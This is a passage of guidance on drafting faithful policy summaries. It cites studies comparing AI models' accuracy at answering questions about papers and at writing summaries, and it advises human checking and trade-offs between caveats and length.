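AI seems more reliable when it answers specific questions than when it writes summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no false or distorted statements, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. Both models did leave information out. By contrast, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were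 the main fault in AI-written summaries of clinical trials, though only one person scored the 51 outputs.

Drafters could therefore have AI fill in the source table by answering questions such as "Were the safeguards on?", and then check the answers themselves. If AI writes any of the text, a person should still approve every sentence, and the change record should name the model and include the instructions, because different instructions can produce different errors.

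### What to do when space or time runs out

The faithful version of the UK result is about twice as long as the alarming one. If every sentence grew that much, a three-page summary would fill six pages, and some ministers would read only the headline. Extra caveats also make a text harder to read. Four doctoral students in the study by Liao and colleagues rated the effort of reading GPT-6 Astra's caveated paragraphs at 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.55 for its polished ones. They answered every question about the content correctly for both versions, so the caveats added effort without measurably improving their understanding.

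Drafters who run out of space should cut whole findings before cutting conditions that would change a decision. An official can look up a missing finding in the full report, but has no reason to look up a condition they don't know exists.

After a serious incident, a reader test with a second round could delay a warning that ministers need that day. The summary's writers could publish a provisional version once a colleague has checked each sentence against its source. They could then run the reader test, starting with the sentence ministers are most likely to act on, before revising the summary.
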